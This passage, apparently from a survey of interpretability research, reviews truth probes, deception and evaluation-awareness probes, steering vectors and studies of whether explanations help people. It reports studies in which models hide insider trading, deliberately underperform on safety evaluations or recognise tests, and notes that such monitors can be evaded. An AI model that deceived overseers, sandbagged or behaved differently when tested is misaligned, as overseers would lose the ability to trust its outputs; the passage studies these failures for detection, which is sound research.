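Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find truth without labels, by relying on the fact that a claim and its negation can't both be true. In their method, contrast-consistent search, each question appears twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". They record both activations and subtract the average for all the "Yes" versions from one and the average for all the "No" versions from the other, so that the probe can't simply read the last word. The probe gives each version a probability of being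 true, and training minimises

$$L = \big(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

where $p^+$ is the probability for "Yes" and $p^-$ the probability for "No". The first term is smallest when the two add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 have a loss of 0.01. So do 0.1 and 0.9, which means that the method finds a division without determining which side is true.

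Across six models and ten question-answering datasets, this method was about four percentage points more accurate on average than asking the model directly. It also remained accurate when the prompt led the model to give wrong answers. That made it a promising way to find out what a model knows when its answer can't be trusted, as in the Sydney case.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that supervised truth probes trained on affirmative statements did not reliably carry over to the same kinds of statement with "not" inserted. Contrast-consistent search also generalised poorly in their tests. They also objected on conceptual grounds that a probe that tracked popular opinion would satisfy the same consistency conditions as one that tracked truth, because if most people believe a claim, they disbelieve its negation.

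Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved a more general version in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*. Let $h$ be any yes-or-no property of a question, equal to 1 or 0, such as whether it mentions a city beginning with S. A probe can set $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$, which gives

$$L = \big(h - (1 - (1 - h))\big)^2 + \min(h,\, 1 - h)^2 = 0$$

No probe can achieve a loss below zero, so the loss can't favour truth over any other property. The proof allows the probe to be any function, but the actual probe can use only information that is linearly readable from the activations. Whether the probe finds truth in practice therefore depends on which properties the model represents most prominently.

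Their experiments showed that the method often finds something other than truth. They added either "banana" or "shed" at random to the end of film reviews, and the method often sorted the examples by the added word instead of by whether the answer about the review was correct. In another test, they added the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probe tended to learn Alice's opinion. The Sydney prompt also contains an opinion. A probe trained on many such prompts could learn whether each answer agrees with the user, and a researcher might mistake this agreement for the model's own view.

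Marks and Tegmark responded by building better datasets of statements about cities, translations and comparisons of numbers. They trained directions on one dataset and tested them on another. They also paired statements with their opposites, such as "not" versions of the city statements and "smaller than" versions of the comparisons. Directions trained on both kinds of statement generalised better than directions trained on only one of the two. As a control, they trained probes to separate likely from unlikely text, and these did badly on datasets where true statements were not the more likely ones. The model's activations therefore seem to contain more information about truth than probability alone would explain.

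Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offered a simple account of the trouble with negation. Their model of an activation has two directions related to truth:

$$a = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here $\mu$ is an average, $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction $t_G$ always points towards truth, while $t_P$ points towards truth for affirmative statements and away from it for negated ones.

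For example, let $\mu$ be zero, $t_G$ be (1, 0) and $t_P$ be (0, 1). Affirmative statements then have the activation (1, 1) if true and (−1, −1) if false, so a probe trained on them learns the direction (1, 1). Negated statements have (1, −1) if true and (−1, 1) if false. Both score 0 along that direction, so the probe can't tell them apart. If $t_P$ were twice as long, a probe trained on affirmative statements would get every negated statement wrong. Training on both kinds gives (1, 0), which separates true from false statements of either kind. The directions learned from each kind alone, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are at right angles, which is roughly what Marks and Tegmark had found for city statements.

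Balanced datasets therefore answer the objection about negation fairly well. They don't show that a direction represents what the model believes, because the statements are mostly about simple facts that the model has learned and that people generally state correctly. To separate belief from what people say, researchers need cases in which the model outputs something false despite having learned the truth.

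### Deception probes

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, looked for such cases in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained linear probes on the model's activations, using either simple honest and dishonest contrast pairs like those of Zou and colleagues or answers from short role-playing scenarios. They then averaged a probe's scores over the tokens of a response.

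They then tested the probes in more realistic situations. In one, the model acts as a trader who hides insider trading from a manager. In another, it deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a deceptive response higher than an honest one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their best probe had an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999, depending on the test. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, it caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses.

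These are high detection rates for a probe trained on such simple material. But the rarer deception is, the larger the share of flags that are false alarms. Suppose 1,000 out of a million responses are deceptive. The probe catches at least 950 of them, but it also flags about 10,000 honest responses, so only around one flag in eleven is correct. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call probes promising but say they don't yet perform well enough for a robust defence.

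The labels also don't establish what the probe detects. A deceptive response in these tests often comes with an instruction or incentive to deceive, and it may contain text about concealment. A probe could respond to any of this without detecting a conflict between the model's statement and what the model represents as true. *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, 2025) therefore compared monitors that could use activations with monitors that could use only the text. Access to activations improved performance, but only weakly.

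Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) tested lie detectors on a wider range of lies in *Liars' Bench*, using over 70,000 lies and honest responses from four open models. Existing detectors, including a probe, consistently missed certain types of lie. They did worst where the transcript alone didn't show whether the model had lied, as with the Sydney answer. A model can also evade such monitors, so a high detection rate on a fixed set of examples doesn't show that a monitor is reliable.

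### Recognising a test or recognising its format

Probes for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, have a more obvious confound. Researchers usually compare benchmark questions with messages real users sent to a chatbot. Unlike the user messages, the benchmark questions are often tidy and multiple-choice, so a probe could separate them by layout.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied format and purpose separately. She trained a standard probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate benchmark questions from user messages, after matching their lengths. She then had another model rewrite user messages as benchmark-style questions, and used opening lines from a dialogue benchmark as tests in a casual format. A second probe learned from all four groups, so that format no longer predicted the label. The table shows the percentage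 of each group that the probes classified as tests:

| Training | Benchmark questions | Benchmark dialogue | User messages | User messages rewritten as benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four groups | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The standard probe's output tracked format almost perfectly. Rewriting user messages in a formal academic tone, without the benchmark layout, had almost no effect, so the probe responded to the layout rather than the style of language.

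The probe in the second row may have learned only to recognise the dialogue dataset. Its test examples came from the same sources as its training examples, and the opening line of an everyday dialogue contains little to suggest a test. Devbunova instead takes the result as evidence that a probe can learn the real distinction if the training data separates it from format, and *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) likewise describes it as a genuine signal of context. Testing the probe on an unseen source would help to settle this.

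In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) controlled for prompt format in training but not in testing. They built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to "a real user" or "an AI evaluator". They then tested it on user messages and questions from an honesty benchmark, which differ in format as well as purpose. In each of six open models, at least one layer separated the two with an AUROC above 0.7, though several layers scored below chance. A random direction did worse, so the separation is not a generic property of the activations, but it could still come from the difference in format.

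They also checked whether the probe's score for a prompt predicted signs of evaluation awareness in the model's response. The rank correlation stayed below 0.19 at every layer, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for a random direction. This is weak evidence against the probe, because at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no such sign, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

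The direction a probe finds also depends on the wording of the contrast pairs. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) built directions for evaluation awareness from several framings of the same concept. Directions from different framings were much less alike than directions from separate halves of the examples for one framing. Changing the framing also changed which models appeared more aware than others. Averaging over framings can fix such a comparison, but adding more test questions can't. The paper also constructed a direction that carried no information about evaluation. This direction still reproduced much of the published probes' scores because surface features largely predicted the labels. The paper notes that researchers use the same method, with an equally arbitrary choice of prompt, to find directions for truthfulness and refusal.

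Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, used a saliency method to find which features reveal that a prompt is a test. They asked two Phi-3 models to classify prompts as evaluation or deployment, and applied integrated gradients to the gap between the two answers. The top 5% of tokens received about 70% of the total score in the smaller model, mostly for features such as multiple-choice markers, and about 45% in the larger one. They conclude that smaller models match patterns while larger ones use more of the context.

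The maps are consistent with that conclusion but don't establish it. A model could rely on a few meaningful words or on many features of the format. The maps were also computed with zero embeddings as the reference. That setting missed most of the planted single tokens in BERT, and it wasn't tested on these models with a planted cue.

The planted-cue design can be adapted to this question. Hua and colleagues, whose work Devbunova describes, trained a model to behave differently when it recognised an evaluation, then found a direction whose removal suppressed that behaviour. Because they had trained the behaviour in, they knew there was something to find. A model that learned to recognise tests during ordinary training may represent them differently.

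## What changing an activation shows

Suppose a model agrees that Sydney is the capital of Australia, but names Canberra after a researcher subtracts a sycophancy vector from its activations. The researcher would naturally conclude that the vector points along the model's own representation of sycophancy, and that this representation caused the model to agree. The general inference is that a model uses a concept if adding or subtracting the concept's vector changes the model's behaviour as the concept's name would predict.

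Steering is an intervention, so it gives better evidence than a probe. But steering applies the whole vector, at a strength the researcher chose, while the conclusion concerns only the part that matches the label. Mathematically, very different vectors can have the same effect, and a prompt could almost never produce the steered activation, so the conclusion may be wrong. Experiments give an idea of how much this matters in practice.

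### Prompts that move the wrong way

If a model used a single direction for a behaviour, steering along it should shift the model's responses to every relevant prompt the same way. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin et al., 2024) tested this by applying contrastive activation addition to two chat models, Llama-2 7B and Qwen-1.5 14B. The tests used 40 sets of two-option questions about personas, AI risk, sycophancy and truthfulness.

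For each question, they added the vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 times its length. At each strength, they subtracted the other answer's logit from the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour. They fitted a straight line to these differences and called its slope steerability. If the difference is 1 at a strength of −1, 2 with no steering and 3 at a strength of 1, the steerability is 1.

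Earlier studies had mostly reported averages, which can hide failures. If one question has a slope of 3 and another −1, the average is 1, even though the vector pushes the model's answer to the second question the wrong way. Tan and colleagues found negative slopes for every behaviour they tested, and in several datasets nearly half the questions had them. They call many behaviours unsteerable because the median slope was so low.

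Some of this variation came from the answer's label rather than the behaviour. In one dataset about accepting correction, the vector worked better when the target answer was option (B), and in one about self-awareness it worked better when the target was (A). In general, the models were also easier to steer towards "Yes" than towards "No". Tan and colleagues had balanced the options before computing the vectors, so balancing the data isn't enough to remove this bias.

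The vectors transferred fairly well to prompts with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, though their effects were weaker on average, particularly in Qwen. They transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without those instructions. This is a problem for developers, who usually want to steer a model towards something it doesn't already do.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for signs that a steering vector would be unreliable in the activations used to compute it. Contrastive activation addition averages the differences between activations, and this average may represent the individual differences well or badly. For example, the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1) average to (3, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with that average. A cosine similarity of 1 means the same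 direction, and 0 means a right angle. The differences (3, 0) and (−1, 2) average to (1, 1), but their similarities with that average are only 0.71 and 0.32.

Across 36 datasets in the same Llama-2 model, steering was more reliable when the differences agreed more closely and when the activations for the two answers were further apart along the vector. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable where a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. That is plausible, but poorly written questions could also make the differences disagree, even if the representation were perfectly straight. Braun also compared seven ways of prompting for each behaviour. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, so it is hard to single out any of them as the model's own direction for the behaviour.

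In free text, steering can also fail by ruining the answer. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng et al., 2026) generated 1.4 million steered answers from three models of about 2 to 3 billion parameters, using 150 concepts, 50 prompts and many steering strengths. A judge model counted an answer as a success if it expressed the concept and still answered the prompt coherently. Its labels agreed closely with those of human annotators on a sample of 600 answers. Depending on the model and the method, 11% to 23% of the answers succeeded.

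Those figures include results from strengths that were far too low or too high, so someone who tunes the strength will do better. But the best strength varied widely between concepts, and some concepts went from no visible effect to ruining the answer within a narrow range of strengths. Formatting concepts, such as using emojis or capital letters, succeeded only 7% to 15% of the time, while concepts such as including a warning or asking a clarifying question succeeded 13% to 30% of the time.

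Fan and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the outcome from the first few tokens of an answer. They ran those tokens through the model with and without the vector and compared the activations at several layers. For concepts absent from its training data, the classifier scored around 0.7 on macro-F1, a measure that averages accuracy over the possible outcomes and has a maximum of 1. A developer can use such predictions to find a good strength for the vector with little computation. The results also suggest that success depends on how the vector's effect spreads through a particular prompt, so one successful example at a tuned strength is weak evidence about the model in general.

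### Vectors for rival concepts

A steering vector might have the intended effect on every prompt, but for a reason its label doesn't describe. Researchers usually compare steering with the vector to steering with random vectors and to no steering. These comparisons can show that the vector has an effect, but a vector for a related concept might have the same effect.

Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, therefore compare each vector with one built in the same way for a rival ethical theory. The two theories are Kantian deontology, in which the rule behind an act decides whether it is right, and act utilitarianism, in which the resulting welfare does. Each vector is the difference between activations recorded after an instruction to apply one theory and after a neutral instruction to give a decision and reasons. A separate language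 model scored each steered answer from 0 to 1 on how far it applied each theory.

Their measure of specificity averages how much better each vector does on its own framework than its rival does:

$$\text{specificity} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(Y_K(v_K) - Y_K(v_U)\big) + \big(Y_U(v_U) - Y_U(v_K)\big)\Big]$$

Here $Y_K(v_U)$ is the Kantian score under the utilitarian vector, and the other terms follow the same pattern. Suppose an unsteered answer scores 0.3 on both frameworks, and either vector raises both scores to 0.5. Each vector seems to succeed compared with no steering, but the specificity is 0.

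Xu and Sun treated a specificity of 1/12, or about 0.08, as the smallest useful effect. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on eight moral dilemmas not used to build the vectors. Asking for an ethical framework in the prompt raised that framework's score and lowered its rival's, for a combined change of 0.75 to 1 point. The vectors moved both scores alike, and no setting in the main experiment reached 1/12. At the largest dose, the Kantian and utilitarian vectors produced word-for-word identical answers in between a twentieth and a third of cases. In two of the models, nearly all of these identical answers differed from the unsteered answer, so both vectors had changed it in the same way.

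The main experiment made fairly small changes, at most half the size of the natural difference between the instructed and neutral activations. Xu and Sun later tried changes equal to the full difference and to twice that, but the pairs of vectors still produced at most about a sixth of the separation that prompting did.

The geometry explains most of this. Any two vectors can be written as a shared part plus or minus a distinguishing part:

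$$v_K = s + d, \qquad v_U = s - d$$

If the shared part $s$ is (4, 0) and $d$ is (0, 1), the vectors $s + d$ and $s - d$ are (4, 1) and (4, −1), and $d$ accounts for 1/17, or about 6%, of each vector's squared length. In the three models, $d$ accounted for 5% to 8%. The shared part closely resembled the effect of a generic instruction to apply an ethical framework without naming one, so a vector labelled "Kantian" mostly represented ethical theory in general.

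Xu and Sun used the same method to build vectors for optimism and pessimism, which had much less in common than the vectors for the ethical frameworks. Each moved answers towards its own tone. At twice the natural size, the pair passed the 1/12 threshold in all three models and produced between a quarter and four-tenths of the separation that prompting did. The method can evidently produce vectors specific to a concept, provided that the prompts used to build them differ mainly in that concept. For the ethical frameworks, steering along $d$ alone at several times its natural size also recovered a quarter to four-tenths of prompting's effect before the answers became noticeably worse.

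They also tried to reproduce the prompt's effect by copying the activations at the last prompt token, at every layer, from a run with the framework instruction into a run without it. This recovered at most a tenth of the effect. They infer that the instruction works through its own tokens, which the model can keep attending to as it writes and which an edit at a single position doesn't supply.

The central comparison uses only 32 dilemmas, and a second judge model agreed only weakly with the first on the Kantian scores. The finding that the answers were identical doesn't depend on any judge, though.

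The same doubt applies to a sycophancy vector. It may mostly represent a general tendency to agree, with only a small part specific to users who are wrong. One way to check is to compare it with a vector for agreeing with users who are right. If subtracting either vector makes the model reject a user's correct answer, "Canberra", as readily as the wrong answer, "Sydney", then the sycophancy vector controls agreement in general, and a developer who relied on it would get a model that contradicts users whether or not they are right. Xu and Sun raise a similar concern about vectors that suppress evaluation awareness.

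### A readable state that does not steer

A researcher can also find a state that is easy to read but fail to change behaviour with it. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) studied the realisation effect, a pattern in how people gamble. People whose shares have fallen tend to take bigger risks if they haven't sold them, hoping to win the money back, and smaller risks if they have sold and accepted the loss.

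They wrote pairs of prompts that described the same kind of gain or loss as either open or settled, and recorded the activations of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, at layer 18. From 756 pairs, they calculated the average difference between settled and open. They then checked how often the settled prompt in a new pair scored higher along this direction:

| Prompts | Pairs | Settled prompt scored higher |
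|---|---|---|
| Original set, held out for validation | 756 | 91.1% |
| Original set, asking for a risky choice | 324 | 80.6% |
| Written by another model | 28 | 92.9% |
| Written by another model, asking for a risky choice | 12 | 75.0% |

In the steering test, Gemma had to name a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a level of risk from 1 to 5. Walsh and Barkett pushed its activations along the direction on 648 prompts, about 475 of which gave usable answers at each strength. Pushing towards "settled" raised the average wager by 7 to 15 francs, depending on the strength. Pushing towards "open" also raised it, by 12 francs, although it should have lowered it. The median change was zero at every strength, for both the wager and the risk level.

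The readout had at first seemed to predict behaviour. Prompts that scored one standard deviation higher along the direction came with wagers 84 francs larger. Controlling for the prompt's subject, the amounts involved and other features reduced the difference to 5 francs, which was no longer statistically significant. Both the readout and the wager had depended on how the prompts were written.

Walsh and Barkett think the direction most likely tracks the meaning of the prompt but doesn't feed into the process that chooses the number. They reject the idea that the push was too weak, arguing that reversing even a weak push should have reversed the effect. That argument isn't convincing, because a push with no real influence would produce this same mixture of small changes in either direction.

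The study's own check is also inconclusive. It had Gemma label each scenario as "realized" or "paper", the most direct use Gemma could make of the state. Steering changed the share of "realized" labels only from 14.0% to 19.8% in one direction and to 12.0% in the other, and the check used a slightly different vector and some prompts with duplicated instructions. The study is good evidence that a direction can be easy to read but useless for steering by the standard method. It is weaker evidence that Gemma doesn't use the distinction, since steering at another layer or at more than one token might have worked.

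### What later layers do with an edit

When steering changes a model's answer, the model may have used the edited activation as information to compute the answer, or the edit may have directly pushed the output towards certain words. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) introduces a task that distinguishes these two cases.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a series of moves through eight possible states and write down the state after each move. Each state includes a bit that depends on the order of the moves. At one step, they changed the activations that represent the bit but left the written token alone. They knew the rules, so they could predict how the edit should affect the next state. Suppose the written bit is 1 and the next move flips it. The model would normally write 0, but it should write 1 if it computes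 from an edited value of 0.

The model followed the edited value in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% after similar edits in random directions. When Shih and colleagues kept the edit but changed the next move, the model's next state changed to match. They also inserted an activation from a real run in which a conflicting bit had come next. Under the first set of rules, the model applied the current move in 80% of cases and repeated the bit from the other run in 20%. The edit therefore supplied a value to compute with, rather than an answer. They call a location that holds such a value a register. The result held in a second model, Mistral-7B, in at least 93% of cases.

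This is about the strongest kind of evidence for an internal state, though training the model to write down every state probably helped to create the register. Shih and colleagues then examined function vectors, a common kind of steering vector made by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. For English-to-Spanish translation, a prompt gives ten examples, such as "dog" with "perro", followed by a new word. A shuffled version mismatches the pairs, so "dog" might appear with "gato". Adding the function vector to the shuffled prompt makes the model more likely to translate the new word correctly.

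If the vector works by recreating the state the model is in when it translates, two things should follow. Copying the activation from the correct prompt into the same layer should work as well, and so should the vector when scaled down to the natural difference between the two prompts. Shih and colleagues tested this on 64 new prompts per model. They measured how far each edit raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to an alternative. To set a reference value of 1, they copied the correct activation into the chosen layer and every later one:

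| Edit to the shuffled prompt | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct activation, one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Function vector, full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Other vectors at the same strength | 0.175 to 0.665 | −0.316 to 0.085 |

At full strength, the vector was 77 times as long as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. When scaled down to the size of that difference, it had almost no effect. In Llama, other vectors of the same length failed, so the direction mattered. In Qwen, however, a function vector for a different task worked at least as well as the right one.

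In a further test, they kept the task the same but changed which label stood for which answer. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering didn't reverse. Part of the effect was tied to particular words, so the vector can't simply have represented "the correct answer".

These results come from one task and one layer in each model, which the researchers picked because steering worked well there. The layers were also early (the seventh and eighth blocks), so the last token's activation may not yet have contained the necessary information from the examples. Copying that activation would then fail even if the model built a translation state in later layers. In these two cases, someone who saw only the improved answers would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how the vector produced them, but the results don't show that all steering is artificial.

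Keeping an edit to its natural size doesn't fully remove the problem. In subspace patching, a researcher runs the model on two prompts and replaces only the part of one activation that lies along a chosen direction with the same part from the other. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023) describes an illusion that can result, in which the chosen direction combines a part that carries the information but doesn't affect the output with a part that affects the output but is normally inactive.

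In an invented example, the first number in an activation is 1 if the user names Canberra and −1 if the user names Sydney, but later layers ignore it. The second number is always 0 on real prompts, though any other value would change the answer. The two activations are therefore (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Copying the Sydney value into the Canberra activation along the direction (1, 1) means subtracting (1, 1), which gives (0, −1). The nonzero second number changes the answer, so the researcher may wrongly conclude that the model reads the city from this direction, even though patching either number by itself would not have changed the answer.

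Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition is too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under it. They attribute the illusions that appeared in practice to the way the original study trained and evaluated its interventions, but they also say its examples moved the field forward. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the version of the original paper that appeared at a conference in 2024. Under any definition of illusion, the arithmetic above shows that a patch can take all its values from real prompts and still work through a route that those prompts never use.

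### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

Developers who only want to change a model's behavior may not mind how the vector works, but they should ask whether it works better than the alternatives. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. It tested separately how well each method detects whether a passage contains a concept and how well it steers the model to write about that concept.

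They measured detection by AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing. For steering, a judge model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the user's instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which punishes any single failure. Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2, while 2, 2 and 0 give 0. These are the averages over the four layers:

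| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with small adapters (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 0.426 | – |
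| Gradient times input | 0.246 | – |

The linear probe is among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering. This is the same gap between reading and control that appeared in the Gemma gambling study, on a much larger scale. The detection scores are less impressive than they look, because a classifier that only counts words reached 0.914 without using the model's activations. Many of these concepts must therefore have been detectable from the words alone.

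Wu and colleagues trained a classifier on the activations, scored tokens with two saliency methods and used the scores to judge whether the concept was present. Both methods did worse than guessing. Reversing the sign of gradient times input would have raised its result from 0.246 to 0.754, so its token scores did contain some information. Saliency scores are also meant to show what influenced an output, so a poor result at recognising topics is only weak evidence against them.

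Prompting had the highest average steering score, and its lead grew with the size of the model. In the 2-billion-parameter model, ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, scored 0.633 and 0.509 for the two layers, fairly close to 0.698 and 0.731 for prompting. In the 9-billion-parameter model, ReFT-r1 scored 0.630 and 0.401, while prompting rose to about 1.07. Larger models are probably better at following written requests, and adding a vector doesn't benefit from that in the same way.

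Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, dispute the low score for sparse autoencoders. When they chose and labelled the features with a supervised procedure, steering came close to AxBench's reference result for LoRA, which was itself well below prompting. Wu and colleagues had already attributed the poor scores partly to shallow automatic labels. The new result is stronger evidence that the features are useful for steering than that they can be found without supervision.

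AxBench measures side effects only through fluency and attention to the instruction. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested for a wider range with SteerScope, a suite of 15 measures that they applied to 23 methods on the same two Gemma-2 models. The measures include general knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. To compare methods, they put 11 kinds of damage on a common scale and averaged them.

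Any method of editing activations that made the model express the concept more strongly than prompting did also caused more damage on average. The strongest method, A-PSR, learns a direction and varies how strongly it pushes activations along it from token to token. In the larger model, it increased how strongly the concept was expressed by 1.30 points on the 2-point scale, with an average loss of 0.12 across the side effects. Methods that learn their edits by training generally did better than those that subtract averages.

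In the smaller model, difference-of-means vectors harmed responses more in four other languages than in English. They raised the expression of a concept by about 0.31 points in both cases, but the loss of relevance to the user's request grew from 0.27 in English to 0.61 in the other languages, and the loss of fluency grew from 0.26 to 0.58. A researcher who checked only that the concept still appeared would have missed most of this damage. Prompting raised the concept's expression by 0.96 in English and 1.03 in the other languages, while relevance fell by 0.11 and 0.20 and fluency hardly changed.

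Weak pushes sometimes improved measures unrelated to the target. Pushing in the opposite direction removed or reversed these gains, so they did not come from small disturbances in general. Yang and colleagues suggest that the vectors also contain other concepts, which fits the result for the ethical frameworks.

The comparison covers two small models from one family, and the ranking depends partly on giving every side effect equal weight. The average also leaves out an advantage of steering, which is that a developer can gradually increase a vector's strength and get a stronger effect than a prompt achieves, if the side effects are acceptable for the purpose.

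### What a successful intervention does license

If subtracting a sycophancy vector stops the model from agreeing about Sydney, the researcher can conclude that this edit, at this layer and strength, changes the answer to prompts like the ones tested. That may be enough for a developer, as long as the results include the prompts where the edit had the opposite effect and any damage to the model's other behaviour. The researcher can attribute the effect to sycophancy in particular only if vectors for related concepts have a different effect.

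To claim that the edit changed what the model treats as true, the researcher would need a test more like the register experiment. Suppose an edit of natural size is meant to mark the user's statement about Sydney as false. The researcher can end the prompt with "Is that right?" in one run and "Am I wrong?" in another. A model that computes from the edited state should answer "No" to the first question and "Yes" to the second. A vector that merely favours "No" would produce "No" both times, so the first question alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

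Passing that test would be good evidence that the model can use such a state, but to explain the original "Yes", the researcher also has to read the state in the unedited run. If the model already represented the statement as false in that run, as Pandey's experiments suggest it often does, then the agreement arose later in the computation, and the edit worked by strengthening a signal that later processing had overridden.

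## Whether the explanations help people

An explanation can accurately reflect a model's computation and still not help the person reading it. Researchers call a model simulatable if people can predict its behaviour on new inputs, and they test an explanation by checking whether people make better predictions with it than without it. For example, if a saliency map of the Sydney prompt puts most of the weight on "I think", someone who understands the map should be able to predict what the model would say to a user who asks whether Sydney is the capital without offering an opinion.

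### Predicting the model instead of rating the explanation

The test has two forms. In forward simulation, people study examples of a model's inputs and outputs, with or without explanations, and then predict its output on new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they see one input and the model's output, and predict what the model will do when someone alters the input. In both, researchers can check the predictions by running the model. They have no such check when they ask people whether they like or trust an explanation, and a convincing but false explanation may get high ratings.

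Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, collected 2,166 predictions in 39 tests with undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of small neural classifiers, much simpler than current language models. The text classifier labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and the tabular classifier used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

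The design avoided several problems in earlier studies. LIME explanations include the model's predicted probability, which would give away the answer, so students in the forward test learned from one set of examples and made predictions on another. The classifier was wrong on half of the inputs, so students who just gave the true label would score 50%. Each student also made predictions for the same items before and after seeing explanations, which gave a baseline.

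Hase and Bansal compared LIME with four other methods. Anchor finds a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the prediction almost always stays the same. Decision Boundary shows a series of edits that reverses the prediction, Prototype shows a similar known example, and Composite combines all of these. The students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, and the average rating:

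| Method | Text: change | Text: rating | Tabular: change | Tabular: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 | 4.78 | +11.25 | 5.36 |
| Anchor | +1.71 | 3.86 | +5.01 | 4.99 |
| Prototype | +3.68 | 4.45 | +1.68 | 4.20 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.93 | 3.85 | +5.27 | 4.61 |
| Composite | +3.80 | 4.47 | +0.33 | 5.10 |

Without explanations, the students' predictions were correct about 63% of the time on text and 71% on tabular data. LIME's gain on tabular data was the only one in the table clearly above zero, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 20 percentage points. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by type of test, Prototype improved counterfactual predictions by 9.53 points, with an interval of about 1 to 18. Two of the 20 comparisons were therefore significant, and chance alone would produce about one at the usual 5% threshold. Prototype is also itself a classifier, so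 its users were predicting a different model from the other students.

No method clearly improved students' accuracy on text, but the margins of error were 9 to 13 points, so a moderate benefit is possible. Students' ratings of the explanations were a poor guide to how much the explanations helped. LIME had the highest average rating on text but improved accuracy by only about one point. On text questions where students rated an explanation and then made a prediction, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points.

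A correct explanation may not help people, as one failure shows. The classifier rated a review of "a bittersweet film" as positive, but its prediction became negative when "bittersweet" was replaced with "teary" and two other words were changed. Anchor had identified "bittersweet" as enough for a positive prediction, but that explanation doesn't cover reviews without the word. Only 7 of 13 responses were right after the students saw explanations. Saliency scores have a similar limitation, as with the two redundant sentences about Sydney.

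Other early studies were similarly discouraging. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes one by Chandrasekaran and colleagues in which highlighting parts of an image did not help people predict a model's answers to questions about it. Treviso and Martins got a more favourable result for attention-based and deletion-based explanations, but their participants predicted the output from the explanation alone, so an explanation could score well by giving the answer away.

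### What readers take from shaded text

A saliency map can help people make predictions only if they read its scores correctly. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) tested this step separately.

In the first study, 50 crowdworkers each saw 150 short English review sentences, with darker shading for words that had supposedly mattered more to a model. For each sentence, they rated how important one word was to the model, from 1 to 7. Schuff and colleagues had assigned the shading at random, so it was unrelated to a word's length or meaning. A second study, with 25 participants, used German sentences and a supposed fact-checking model. A third, with 60 participants, used English reviews again, but with integrated gradients scores from a real sentiment classifier.

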